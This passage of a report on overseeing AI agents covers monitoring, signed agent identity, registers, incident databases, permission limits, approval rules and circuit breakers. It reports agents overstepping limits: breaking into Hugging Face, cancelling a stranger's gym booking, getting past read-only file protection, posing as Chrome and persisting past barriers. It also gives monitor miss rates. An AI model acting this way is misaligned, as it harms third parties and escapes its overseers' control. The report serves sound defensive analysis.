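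Combining records from many agents can also reveal changes too small to see in one. Suppose each agent handles 50 bookings a day and normally gets 1% wrong, and a faulty update raises this to 2%. One agent's average daily errors rise from 0.5 to 1, which nobody would notice. Across 1,000 agents, the total rises from about 500 to about 1,000. If the errors were independent, the total would normally vary by only about 22 either way, so the increase would be obvious on the first day. Copies of one model tend to err together, so the total normally varies more, but a doubling that lasted several days would still stand out.

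Only someone who can see all the agents can make that comparison. Users see only their own agents, and website operators often can't tell which visitors are agents. A model's supplier sees many agents, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same agent session. An agent that switches between suppliers' models, as MJ Rathbun did, is even harder to follow.

When one agent in Claude Code hands a task to another, Anthropic's classifier compares the task with the user's own words. A monitor watching only the second agent could not tell whether the user wanted the task done, because that agent gets the task only from the first. The classifier also reviews everything the second agent did before its results return to the first. This works for agents in the same program, but not for strangers' agents that meet on a website.

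If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, whatever misleads the agents may also mislead the monitor. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model for the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

Governments can monitor some risks from groups of agents without seeing what any individual agent does. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. In that period, tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein tested the method in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, tracking tools for making payments. One risk is that many agents could withdraw their users' money at once and cause a bank run. A surge in downloads of banking tools would be an early warning, but it would not show that a run had begun,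 because Stein counts downloads rather than actions.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

An agent that handles email, a calendar and restaurant bookings, as Bird's did, leaves a record of much of its user's life. The record also includes messages from people who never chose to deal with an agent and may not know that their messages are being kept.

Collecting less data protects these people's privacy but makes monitoring less accurate. Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that was given only an agent's actions, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Whether a cancellation is authorised depends on what the user said, which is often the most private part of the record.

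Who reads the record and how long they keep it also matter. A program that checks each action and then discards the text exposes much less than a transcript that employees can open months later. But harm may be discovered late, and investigators then need the transcript. OpenAI took eight days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by then records kept for only a week would have been deleted.

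Anthropic measured agents' autonomy with a more private method, which limited what the researchers could check and report. A model sorted the actions into groups, and the researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check its sorting. They also could not determine whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. They left out groups with too few actions or customers because these could identify somebody. If agents belonging to three customers were cancelling strangers' bookings, that group might be too small to appear in the results, even though a monitor should detect it.

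Such methods are much better at measuring general trends. Anthropic has used one on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But to compare manual approval with auto mode, it graded individual sessions, using only those from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Asking permission is fairer to users, though people with something to hide are presumably less likely to give it.

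A partial solution is to delete the text of conversations early and keep a short list of the time, site and type of each action for longer. A supplier could use the list to find out which agent had cancelled a gym booking, without keeping anybody's email. But even this list can reveal private information if the site is a cancer clinic's booking page.

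## Agent identity, registers and incident reports

Hugging Face had records of what the agents did during the July 2026 break-in, but it could not tell whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward. Records of an agent's actions are much less useful to outsiders if nothing in them leads to a person or company.

*Agent identity* is verifiable information about which agent is acting on a site and who is responsible for the agent. An agent that identifies itself usually sends only a name with each request, such as ChatGPT-User, and any other program can send the same name. Some suppliers also publish the network addresses their agents use, which are harder to fake. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, where a site can learn little from the address about who is using the computer, and dedicated addresses are expensive.

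*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often sites refuse a request because of the unverified name it carries. The researchers requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name. Of the sites that served a request labelled Chrome, 21% refused one labelled ChatGPT-User and 0.5% refused one labelled Firefox. The researchers then asked Anthropic's real agent to fetch 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. Many sites were evidently refusing the imitation rather than Anthropic. The real agent used a published address but also different software, so the address may not explain the whole difference.

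### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent identify itself with a digital signature instead of an unproven name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, and Major works at Google. Their document is still a draft, and since 1 September 2026 it has been in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

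Suppose a supplier called Acme runs an agent that wants to read a gym's timetable.

1. Acme creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent chooses which parts of its request to sign. They must include the name of the gym's site and the address of Acme's directory, and the signature also covers its own start and expiry times.
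3. The agent computes the signature with the private key. It sends the signature with the request, along with a list of the signed parts and the directory's address.
4. The gym's server fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
5. The server classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and the gym decides how to treat each class. A request is unverified if, for example, Acme's directory is offline.

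The agent uses the private key *k* and the signed parts *m* to compute *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*). The gym then computes Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) with the public key *K*. The check succeeds only if *s* came from *k* and nobody has changed *m*. Publishing *K* is safe because working out *k* from *K* is impractical.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key from Acme's directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use the same key, so the signature does not show that a language model is involved either.

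A signature is therefore no evidence of good conduct. The Melbourne agent could have correctly signed its cancellation of a stranger's booking. The gym would then have known where to send a complaint, and could have blocked or limited further requests from the same source. But a supplier with a bad record can abandon its directory and start another, so complaints and blocks deter only suppliers who want sites to recognise them.

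The minimum signature covers the name of the gym's site but not the page, the type of action or the content of the message. Somebody who copied the signature from a request to read the timetable could attach it to a cancellation, and the gym would attribute the cancellation to Acme. Meunier and Major recommend but do not require that signatures expire within 24 hours and that agents sign more of the request. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, had warned that the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use and asked for comments on a proposal to tie each signature to one encrypted connection.

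If a thief obtains Acme's private key, Acme can remove the matching public key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the directory expire.

### How a credential can carry a user's permission

Web Bot Auth leaves delegated authority to other standards. Pattison and colleagues suggest extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a design in which the user's identity provider, the service that confirms who they are, issues a signed *delegation token*. The token specifies the agent's operator, the site that may accept it, the actions it covers and when it expires. It refers to the user by a different pseudonym for each site.

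Chowdhury designed the token for reading and paying for web pages, but a gym could also use it. Suppose a member's token lets Acme's agent book classes for a week. When the agent asks for a place, the gym checks Acme's signature, then checks that the token names Acme and the gym, covers booking and is still valid. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation, the gym refuses because the token covers only booking. A thief who runs another company's agent cannot use the token either, because it names Acme.

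| What the gym wants to know | Valid signature alone | Signature with delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose key signed the request | Yes | Yes |
| Which member the agent acts for | No | Yes, by pseudonym |
| Whether the member permitted this kind of action | No | Yes |
| Whether the member wants this particular action | No | No |
| Whether the action wrongs someone else | No | No |

The last two rows show the limits of any credential. OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31, and a token allowing purchases of up to $50 would not have stopped it. Even if a token covers cancellations, the gym still has to check that the reservation belongs to the member.

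Permission also becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Checking all this takes little computing. Chowdhury's trial version added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request. The harder task is getting suppliers, identity providers and sites to agree on what a permission such as "book classes" includes.

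### Chan and colleagues' proposals

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, so that two conversations with the same model would have different identifiers. The identifier could link to information such as the system's safety documentation or its record of past incidents. A site could then treat an agent with a history of unwanted cancellations differently from another agent running on the same model.

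*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares what agents need with the shared systems that let people deal with strangers online. Chan and colleagues want infrastructure that attributes actions to agents and the people behind them, shapes how agents interact, and detects and remedies harm. Their examples include separate channels for agent traffic, ways for agents to make binding commitments, incident reporting, and *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's action. A rollback would have helped the stranger in Melbourne more than any identifier, because the agent admitted what it had done but could not restore the place.

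These proposals depend on one another. An incident record is useful only if the agent keeps the same identifier, and a site can offer a rollback only if it has kept enough information to reverse the action.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses, while six presented themselves as the Chrome browser. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

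More suppliers may sign their requests now, but the standard is developing slowly. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol, gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its main specifications. The group adopted its current draft four months after that date. Meanwhile, companies have built their own systems on earlier drafts. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a list of "signed agents" that the company recognises by their signatures. Operators apply to join the list through a form.

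### Anonymity and gatekeeping

People can read a public website without giving a name, and an agent that signs its requests gives up some of that anonymity. How much it gives up depends on who owns the key. If a million people use Acme's agents, a signature shows only that one of them may be visiting. Somebody who runs OpenClaw at home with their own key would be recognisable at every site the agent visits. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals, and say that an agent meant to stay unidentified should not use the protocol.

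Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a user could have visited anonymously, the agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without revealing who. Chowdhury's pseudonyms come close to this, because two sites cannot match their visitors by comparing pseudonyms. But the identity provider has to know which site each token is for, so it could list the sites a user sends an agent to. If it did, the user might lose more privacy than if the sites had known their name, because one company would see all the visits.

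Identification also gives power to whoever decides which identities to accept. Cloudflare and another traffic company, Akamai, serve 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Most refusals of agents that fetch pages for users came from sites whose robots.txt files did not exclude them, so nobody could have predicted these refusals from the owners' published rules. According to Chowdhury, more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare, which from 15 September 2026 blocked agents by default on new sites' pages with advertising. Many owners will probably never change a default, so one company's choice can determine whether agents are blocked on sites whose owners never considered the question.

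Web Bot Auth needs no gatekeeper, because any site can fetch a public key and check a signature. A small site may still prefer to let the company that handles its traffic decide which agents to admit, and an unknown developer must then satisfy that company. This is a serious concern for competition, but the filtering also helps sites such as a small forum run by a volunteer, who has neither the time nor the knowledge to judge thousands of agents.

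An agent that identifies itself may also receive a different page from the one its user would see. Chen and colleagues found that a major news publisher added a bank's sponsored text to pages it served to visitors identifying themselves as AI systems, but not to pages it served to browsers. A user who asked for a summary could have received the bank's message without knowing it was an advertisement. The practice appears to be rare, since the researchers found only four sites with text for AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy.

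### Agents that do not identify themselves

An agent can get round some refusals simply by calling itself Chrome. In one test by Chen and colleagues, 61% of the refusals that a program met under AI names disappeared when it called itself Chrome. Signatures could give agents less reason to hide their identity, but only if sites reward agents that use them.

People's browsers don't sign requests either, so sites can't solve this by treating every unsigned request as suspicious. Meunier and Major say that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is human. Sites can look for other technical traces, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system that combines several kinds to attribute agents, but suppliers can then change those traces.

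Signatures are more useful for giving agents extra access than for detecting those that hide. A site might let signed agents use a faster service, or read pages their users have paid for, and keep ordinary limits for everyone else. This would give honest suppliers a reason to sign, but agents like those that broke into Hugging Face would not sign.

### The case for a register

A signature identifies an agent to a site only once the agent arrives. Chiodo and Müller propose registers that would let people know which important automated systems exist before those systems meet. Each entry would describe a system, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. They accept that registering every system is infeasible and that companies would object to revealing trade secrets. They would start with the systems that pose the greatest risk of collision, or even with only governments' own systems.

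Two early versions of the idea exist. In 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued guidance calling for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. Cloudflare runs a private directory whose entries include the address of a bot's keys and whether its operator or its end users control it.

Chiodo and Müller argue that making a fraction of systems safe covers a larger fraction of the pairs between systems, counting a pair as covered if it contains at least one safe system. Among *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 systems form 4,950. If regulators make 70 of them safe, the other 30 form 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs among themselves. The remaining 4,515 pairs, about 91%, are covered. In general, making a fraction *f* of a large number of systems safe covers about 1 − (1 − *f*)² of the pairs.

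The argument depends on one well-behaved system being enough to prevent a collision. If both systems have to behave well, the covered share is only *f*².

| Systems dealt with | Pairs covered if one safe system is enough | Pairs covered if both must be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

A price cap in either bookseller's program would have stopped the prices from climbing, so making one of the two systems safe would have been enough. That was not enough for Hugging Face, which did nothing to provoke the agents that broke in. Often a safe system will prevent some collisions but not others. If each safe system independently prevents half of the collisions it would otherwise be in, making 70% of systems safe prevents 1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.5)², or about 58%, of collisions between two systems.

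Some harms do not come from pairs of systems. In Chiodo and Müller's example, electricity companies all switch on customers' devices at 2 a.m. If 70% of that demand moves to other times, the surge falls by 70%, because each company adds its own share. It would fall by 91% if it depended on the number of pairs. When many agents flood a queue, an agent that sends fewer requests mainly loses its place. A count of pairs of systems also leaves out harmed people who weren't running a system, such as the stranger in Melbourne.

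Some pairs are also much more likely to collide than others. Most systems never meet, but the 91% still holds if safe systems are spread evenly among those that do. However, careful operators are likely to register first. Suppose a pair of careless systems is ten times as likely to collide as any other pair. The 435 uncovered pairs then count as 4,350, against 4,515 for the other pairs, and dealing with 70% of systems prevents only about half of the collisions.

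A small register can also be more useful than the formula suggests if some pairs of systems are more likely to cause harm than others. If every harmful interaction among 100 systems involves one of five large platforms, making those five safe could prevent all the harmful interactions, even though the five appear in only about 10% of pairs. Regulators would therefore do better to choose systems by how much contact they have with others than to aim for a percentage.

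Registering a system tells others that it exists but does not make it safe, because somebody still has to act on that information. Chiodo and Müller therefore propose licences and automatic shutoffs as well. Individual agents are also hard to register, because one supplier may start thousands that each last a few minutes. Registering the supplier and the product would be more practical, but someone running OpenClaw at home might not appear in the register at all.

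### Monitoring agents from public data

Without a register, researchers can still learn something from what developers publish. Stein examined 177,436 tools, all written for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to software and data. The tools came from two public sources, the code-sharing site GitHub and the directory Smithery. Stein estimated use from download counts on two services that distribute software packages, which covered 42,498 of the tools, or about 24%.

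Stein used automated classification to sort the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or change something. The classification also separated tools with one narrow purpose from general ones, such as those that control a whole web browser. To judge the stakes, Stein matched each tool to occupations in a US government database that rates how much the decisions in each job matter.

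Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. About half of the use was in the United States, though this estimate comes from a download service used mainly in the West. Most tools that make changes were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Agents were also helping to build their own tools. AI assistance was detectable in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

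An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. A regulator watching GitHub could have seen that agents would soon manage people's appointments.

One downloaded copy may serve thousands of people or sit unused. The public sources omit private company tools and those built into commercial products. As agents rely more on general tools, it also becomes harder to infer their actions from a list of tools. A tool called "send cryptocurrency" has a fairly clear use, but an agent could use a tool that clicks a mouse to order a kettle or cancel someone's reservation.

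The stakes ratings have a similar gap because they describe how much a decision matters in an occupation but not how it could harm a stranger. A tool for booking gym classes would probably rate as low-stakes, as the Melbourne booking did for Bird.

### What incident databases can measure

Incident databases start from the harm instead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that includes the entry *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for calling the case an incident, and the OECD warns that the contents do not represent its official views. The entry describes the agent as acting autonomously but also attributes the harm to "misuse", although Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone. It lists reputational harm without identifying whose reputation suffered,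 and does not mention the public doubts about Bird's story.

A researcher who used such labels to count cases of deliberate misuse could easily include this one by mistake. The entry is still a good starting point because it links to news articles that readers can compare. Databases of this kind can show that a failure has happened, what forms it takes and which industries it has affected. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

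The same number of recorded incidents can reflect a falling or a rising incident rate, depending on how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a database records 20 incidents involving agents one year and 60 the next, while the number of tasks people give agents grows from 10 million to 100 million. If the database includes every incident, the rate fell from 2 per million tasks to 0.6. But if journalists covered one incident in ten in the first year and, as the novelty wore off, only one in a hundred in the second, the true number rose from 200 to 6,000, and the rate tripled from 20 per million tasks to 60.

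A database also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or about 700, depending on whether the database counts attacks or agents. A database would also miss harms that nobody notices. For example, a gym member whose booking has disappeared might assume they forgot to confirm it.

Sites' own records could reveal some of these cases. In Chowdhury's design, a site issues a signed receipt for each signed request it serves. The receipt shows the operator, the declared purpose and the time, and the site keeps it in a log where later changes can be detected. A gym with such a log could list the cancellations agents made and ask those members whether they had wanted to cancel, though the list would not include cancellations by an agent posing as Chrome.

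## Limits on what an agent can do

A gym that keeps a log of agents' cancellations can find out which members lost a place, but only afterwards. Limits work earlier, by making an action impossible, slower or easier to reverse. The person running an agent can set some limits, and the site it visits can set others. An exchange, a payment network or another intermediary can also stop traffic between the two.

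### Limits the user can set

The narrower an agent's permissions, the less damage a mistake can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches on a company's computers and has permission to change almost any file. Somebody outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If it had been able to write only to the folders that patches change, the same request would have failed harmlessly.

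Software enforces limits on an agent more reliably than instructions do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it. The agent must also be unable to lift the limit itself. In Lim and Neo's tests, agents got past read-only protection on files in about nine out of ten sessions, because nothing stopped them from changing the setting.

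Caps limit how much an agent can use a permission it has. In January 2026 a software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave the agent OpenClaw access to his text messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also texted random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A cap of 20 messages an hour would have stopped the agent after 20 in the first hour, though some of those might still have gone to random contacts.

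A spending cap needs to cover the total as well as each purchase, since an agent limited to £50 at a time can spend £1,000 in 20 purchases. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, whose combined bank transfer each month is capped at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. If salaries come to £100,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can overpay by at most £5,000, though the cap doesn't ensure that the right people get the money.

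A preview shows the user what an action would do before it happens. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. For example, it tells the user that a long command for backing up a database will not change the original.

Users can also have an agent choose actions that are easy to undo, such as saving an email as a draft or moving a file to the bin. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

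### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent that asks its user about every action wastes their time, but if it never asks, the user has no chance to stop its mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the chance that the user would catch the mistake if asked, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the loss from interrupting the user.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it costs the user *c* every time, and the loss still occurs when the action is wrong and the user misses it, which adds *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

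*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *pqL* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *q* is 80% and an interruption costs £0.50. If the possible loss is £4, asking saves £0.16 on average, which is less than the interruption costs, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the possible loss is £200, asking saves £8 on average, so the agent should ask. The break-even loss is £12.50.

The 80% catch rate is generous. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would raise the break-even loss to about £74. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, and at that rate the £200 loss would barely justify a question. Because of this approval fatigue, each unnecessary question makes later ones less useful.

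Some questions are useless because the user cannot answer them. Willison quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who had asked OpenAI's Astra 6.2 to make a new level for a video game. After two hours, the agent stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its own components wrote to. Browne could not have known, so *q* was close to zero, while *c* included all the time the agent spent waiting.

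The rule also depends on who estimates *p*. An agent that estimates its chance of error at 0.1% when it is really 5% will ask only about losses above £625. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an agent needs approval.

Making an action reversible reduces *L*, so the agent asks fewer questions. If an undo button would cut a £200 loss to £10, the agent no longer needs to ask. IMDA describes a company, Dayos, that sorts its internal IT requests similarly, by how bad an error would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

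| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act without an engineer, subject to regular audits |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor may already have read the employee's files.

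### Counting losses to other people

So far *L* has covered only the user's own loss. Suppose an agent is about to cancel a booking that has a 5% chance of belonging to somebody else. The mistake would cost the user £4 in time spent sorting it out, and the stranger £60.

| Losses counted | What the prompt shows | Chance the user catches the mistake | *pqL* | Ask, if asking costs 50p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
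| User's £4 | The booking's owner | 80% | £0.16 | No |
| User's £4 and stranger's £60 | The booking's owner | 80% | £2.56 | Yes |
| User's £4 and stranger's £60 | Only a booking number | 10% | £0.32 | No |

When the agent counts the stranger's loss, it should ask the user before going ahead, but only if the prompt gives the user enough information to notice the problem. If the prompt shows only a booking number, asking is not worthwhile.

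That does not make it right to go ahead without asking, because the rule compares asking with acting and leaves out doing nothing. Going ahead has an expected loss of 5% of £64, or £3.20. If a correct cancellation is worth only £2 to the user, the agent should leave the booking alone until it can find out whose it is. Even a much larger benefit would not give the user the right to cancel a stranger's booking.

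A user may also see that the booking is someone else's and approve the cancellation anyway. So when the harm falls entirely on other people, *q* can be low however clear the prompt is, and a fixed prohibition protects them better than asking the user. Anthropic has built such a prohibition into Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic check that replaced most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, the mode's classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier can still fail to recognise such an action, and in an early test by Anthropic it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

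### Limits the site can set

A site can protect other people from an agent's actions without relying on the agent or its user. The most important protection is an *authorisation check*, in which the server confirms that the sender of a request has the right to make it. For example, before cancelling a reservation, the server checks that it belongs to the account making the request and refuses if it doesn't.

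This check would have prevented the loss in Melbourne regardless of what Bird asked for or which model he had connected. Enforcing the advance-booking limit on the server as well as on the web page would have blocked the agent's other workaround.

Most other limits would have been less effective. A spending cap would not have stopped the cancellation because cancelling was free. A rate limit, which restricts how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, would not have helped because the agent needed only one cancellation. A rule in Bird's software allowing only booking requests would have worked, but the gym could not count on every customer to set one. An approval prompt might have worked if it had shown that the place belonged to another member, since Bird tried to reverse the cancellation.

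An undo function would have repaired the damage. A site could hold a cancelled place for ten minutes, notify the member and let them reclaim it with one click. The delay matters little to people on a waiting list, unless the class is about to start. The place might then go empty, so the site would need a shorter period.

Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* advises gym owners to ask their software suppliers about authorisation checks, rate limits, alerts for unusual activity and ways to reverse unauthorised changes. In its statement on the case, ASD told organisations that build websites to scan their software for vulnerabilities, including with AI, and to authenticate users properly. A small gym that rents its booking system can do little of this itself. The supplier is better placed to act, and one fix protects the members of every gym that uses the software.

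### How circuit breakers work

An authorisation check evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot stop harm caused by many permitted requests together. A *circuit breaker* automatically stops activity that passes a set limit. During the Flash Crash, one paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange ran it, so it worked without any trader's cooperation. By contrast, a $2 million limit on a Knight Capital account did not stop the firm's program from trading.

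Chiodo and Müller describe a dinner party that shows why an outside stop can be useful. The host came from a culture where it is rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and one guest from a culture where it is rude to leave food. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until one of the authors explained each custom to the other person. A circuit breaker, such as a limit of three helpings, would have ended the loop without anyone understanding the customs, but it would also have stopped a guest who was simply hungry.

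A lower limit reduces the harm done before the breaker trips on a real fault, but causes more false trips. Suppose agents normally cancel an average of 20 bookings an hour across a chain of gyms, independently of one another. The breaker counts cancellations from the start of each hour and blocks any more once the count passes the limit. The table compares a fast fault, which adds two wrongful cancellations a minute from the start of an hour, with a slow one, which adds an average of ten an hour at random times.

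| Limit per hour | False trips | Wrongful cancellations before the breaker trips, fast fault | Wrongful cancellations before the breaker trips, slow fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One every 3 days | About 27 | About 22 |
| 35 | One every 7 weeks | About 31 | About 64 |
| 40 | One every 4.5 years | About 35 | About 310 |

The higher limit is clearly better against fast faults, because it almost eliminates false trips and adds only eight wrongful cancellations. With slow faults, the better limit depends on how often they happen. If a false trip costs £500, a wrongful cancellation costs £10 and there is one slow fault a year, a limit of 40 costs about £3,200 a year and a limit of 35 about £4,200. With three slow faults a year, a limit of 40 costs about £9,400 and a limit of 35 about £5,400. An operator therefore needs to know how often faults happen and how fast they develop, but both may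 be unknown for a new kind of agent.

Real cancellations are also less regular than the example assumes. If a storm closes the roads, hundreds of members may cancel within an hour for good reason. The breaker would block these cancellations, and members might have to pay for classes they could not reach.

Someone could also trip the breaker on purpose. With the limit at 40, a person who booked and cancelled 41 places at the start of an hour would stop every other member from cancelling until the next hour. A separate limit for each account would prevent this until the person opened more accounts. Slowing requests when the limit is reached, instead of refusing them, would make such an attack less rewarding but let a real fault continue for longer.

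Claude Code's limit of twenty blocked actions in a session is a small circuit breaker too. At auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach the limit after an average of about 5,000 harmless actions. Few sessions are that long today, but false alarms alone will trip a fixed limit more often as agents work for longer.

### The Australian and Singaporean guidance

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Australian document, from the same month, also consists of recommendations.

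The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners differ most from IMDA on which tasks to give an agent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. IMDA asks each organisation to weigh the risks of a particular use, limit them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its examples include payroll and private banking, which most people would call sensitive.

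| | Australia and its partners | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive ones | Those whose remaining risk the organisation accepts |
| Who decides when a person must approve | Designers or operators | The organisation, and users can add limits such as a maximum purchase price |
| If approval is uncertain or unavailable | The agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person | The system refuses the action if nobody can be reached to approve it |
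| If the agent behaves unusually | The system automatically restricts its permissions | The system flags, pauses or ends the run, depending on the risk |

The Australian advice is easier to follow, but it depends on recognising a low-risk task in advance, and Bird's gym booking would have passed as one. The booking would have looked riskier under IMDA's risk factors, because the agent could change data on an outside system, chose its own steps and could take actions that were hard to reverse. IMDA also advises that an agent should have no more authority than its user, and Bird had no right to cancel another member's reservation.

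The Australian document is stricter about failures. It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. That is sensible for the power stations and defence systems the agencies have in mind, though a small business might reasonably accept more risk for a tool that sorts invoices.

Both documents mainly address organisations that build or run agents, and much of their advice protects those organisations. IMDA does list harm to outsiders, such as unfair hiring decisions and external systems overwhelmed by requests. But an organisation could follow most of either document and still overlook somebody like the gym member if it scores a task by how much a mistake would harm the organisation itself.

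### What agent makers do by default

Default settings matter because many people never change them, and those who do often loosen them. Anthropic found that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so permissions that start narrow may not stay narrow.

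Auto mode ignores these very broad rules while it is on. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps as the default for individual and team customers.

Tencent's CodeBuddy can read files freely but still asks for approval before it edits them, runs commands or fetches web pages. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent, unless a later version of the command looks suspicious. OpenClaw's settings, by contrast, are "permissive by default" according to IMDA, which advises against using OpenClaw unmodified with sensitive data or financial transactions.

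Most measurements of how well these limits work come from Anthropic and concern its own product. Anthropic had Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about what it was protecting. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to attacks Anthropic had seen.

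Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher failure rate from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not check. Auto mode would be expected to do worst in ambiguous cases, since Anthropic found that it often misjudges whether a user has consented, so the 81% is not a guide to ordinary work. The test does show that a limit can fail when an agent reaches the same result in a way the limit does not cover.

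Limits also affect how much work gets done. Team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more enthusiastic users to begin with. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this figure as evidence that auto mode is useful, but it doesn't show how many blocks were correct.

### Training agents to stop

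Limits would matter less if agents noticed other people's interests and stopped on their own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend training agents in simulated environments, where they can learn the consequences of their actions without doing real damage. They also recommend rewarding agents for respecting security limits as well as for finishing tasks.

Persistence is difficult to limit because it is often what makes an agent useful. If a web page fails to load, a good agent tries again or finds the information elsewhere. Axios attributes both the gym case and several break-ins by agents to the same tendency to keep looking for another way past a barrier.

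A simple model shows why rewards alone do not easily teach an agent when to keep trying and when to stop. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for finishing a task and *s* points for stopping to report an obstacle. If it has a chance *h* of finishing by permitted means, it learns to continue whenever *h* is greater than *s*. If *s* is zero, it learns never to stop, but if *s* is 0.7, it learns to give up on tasks it had a two-in-three chance of finishing.

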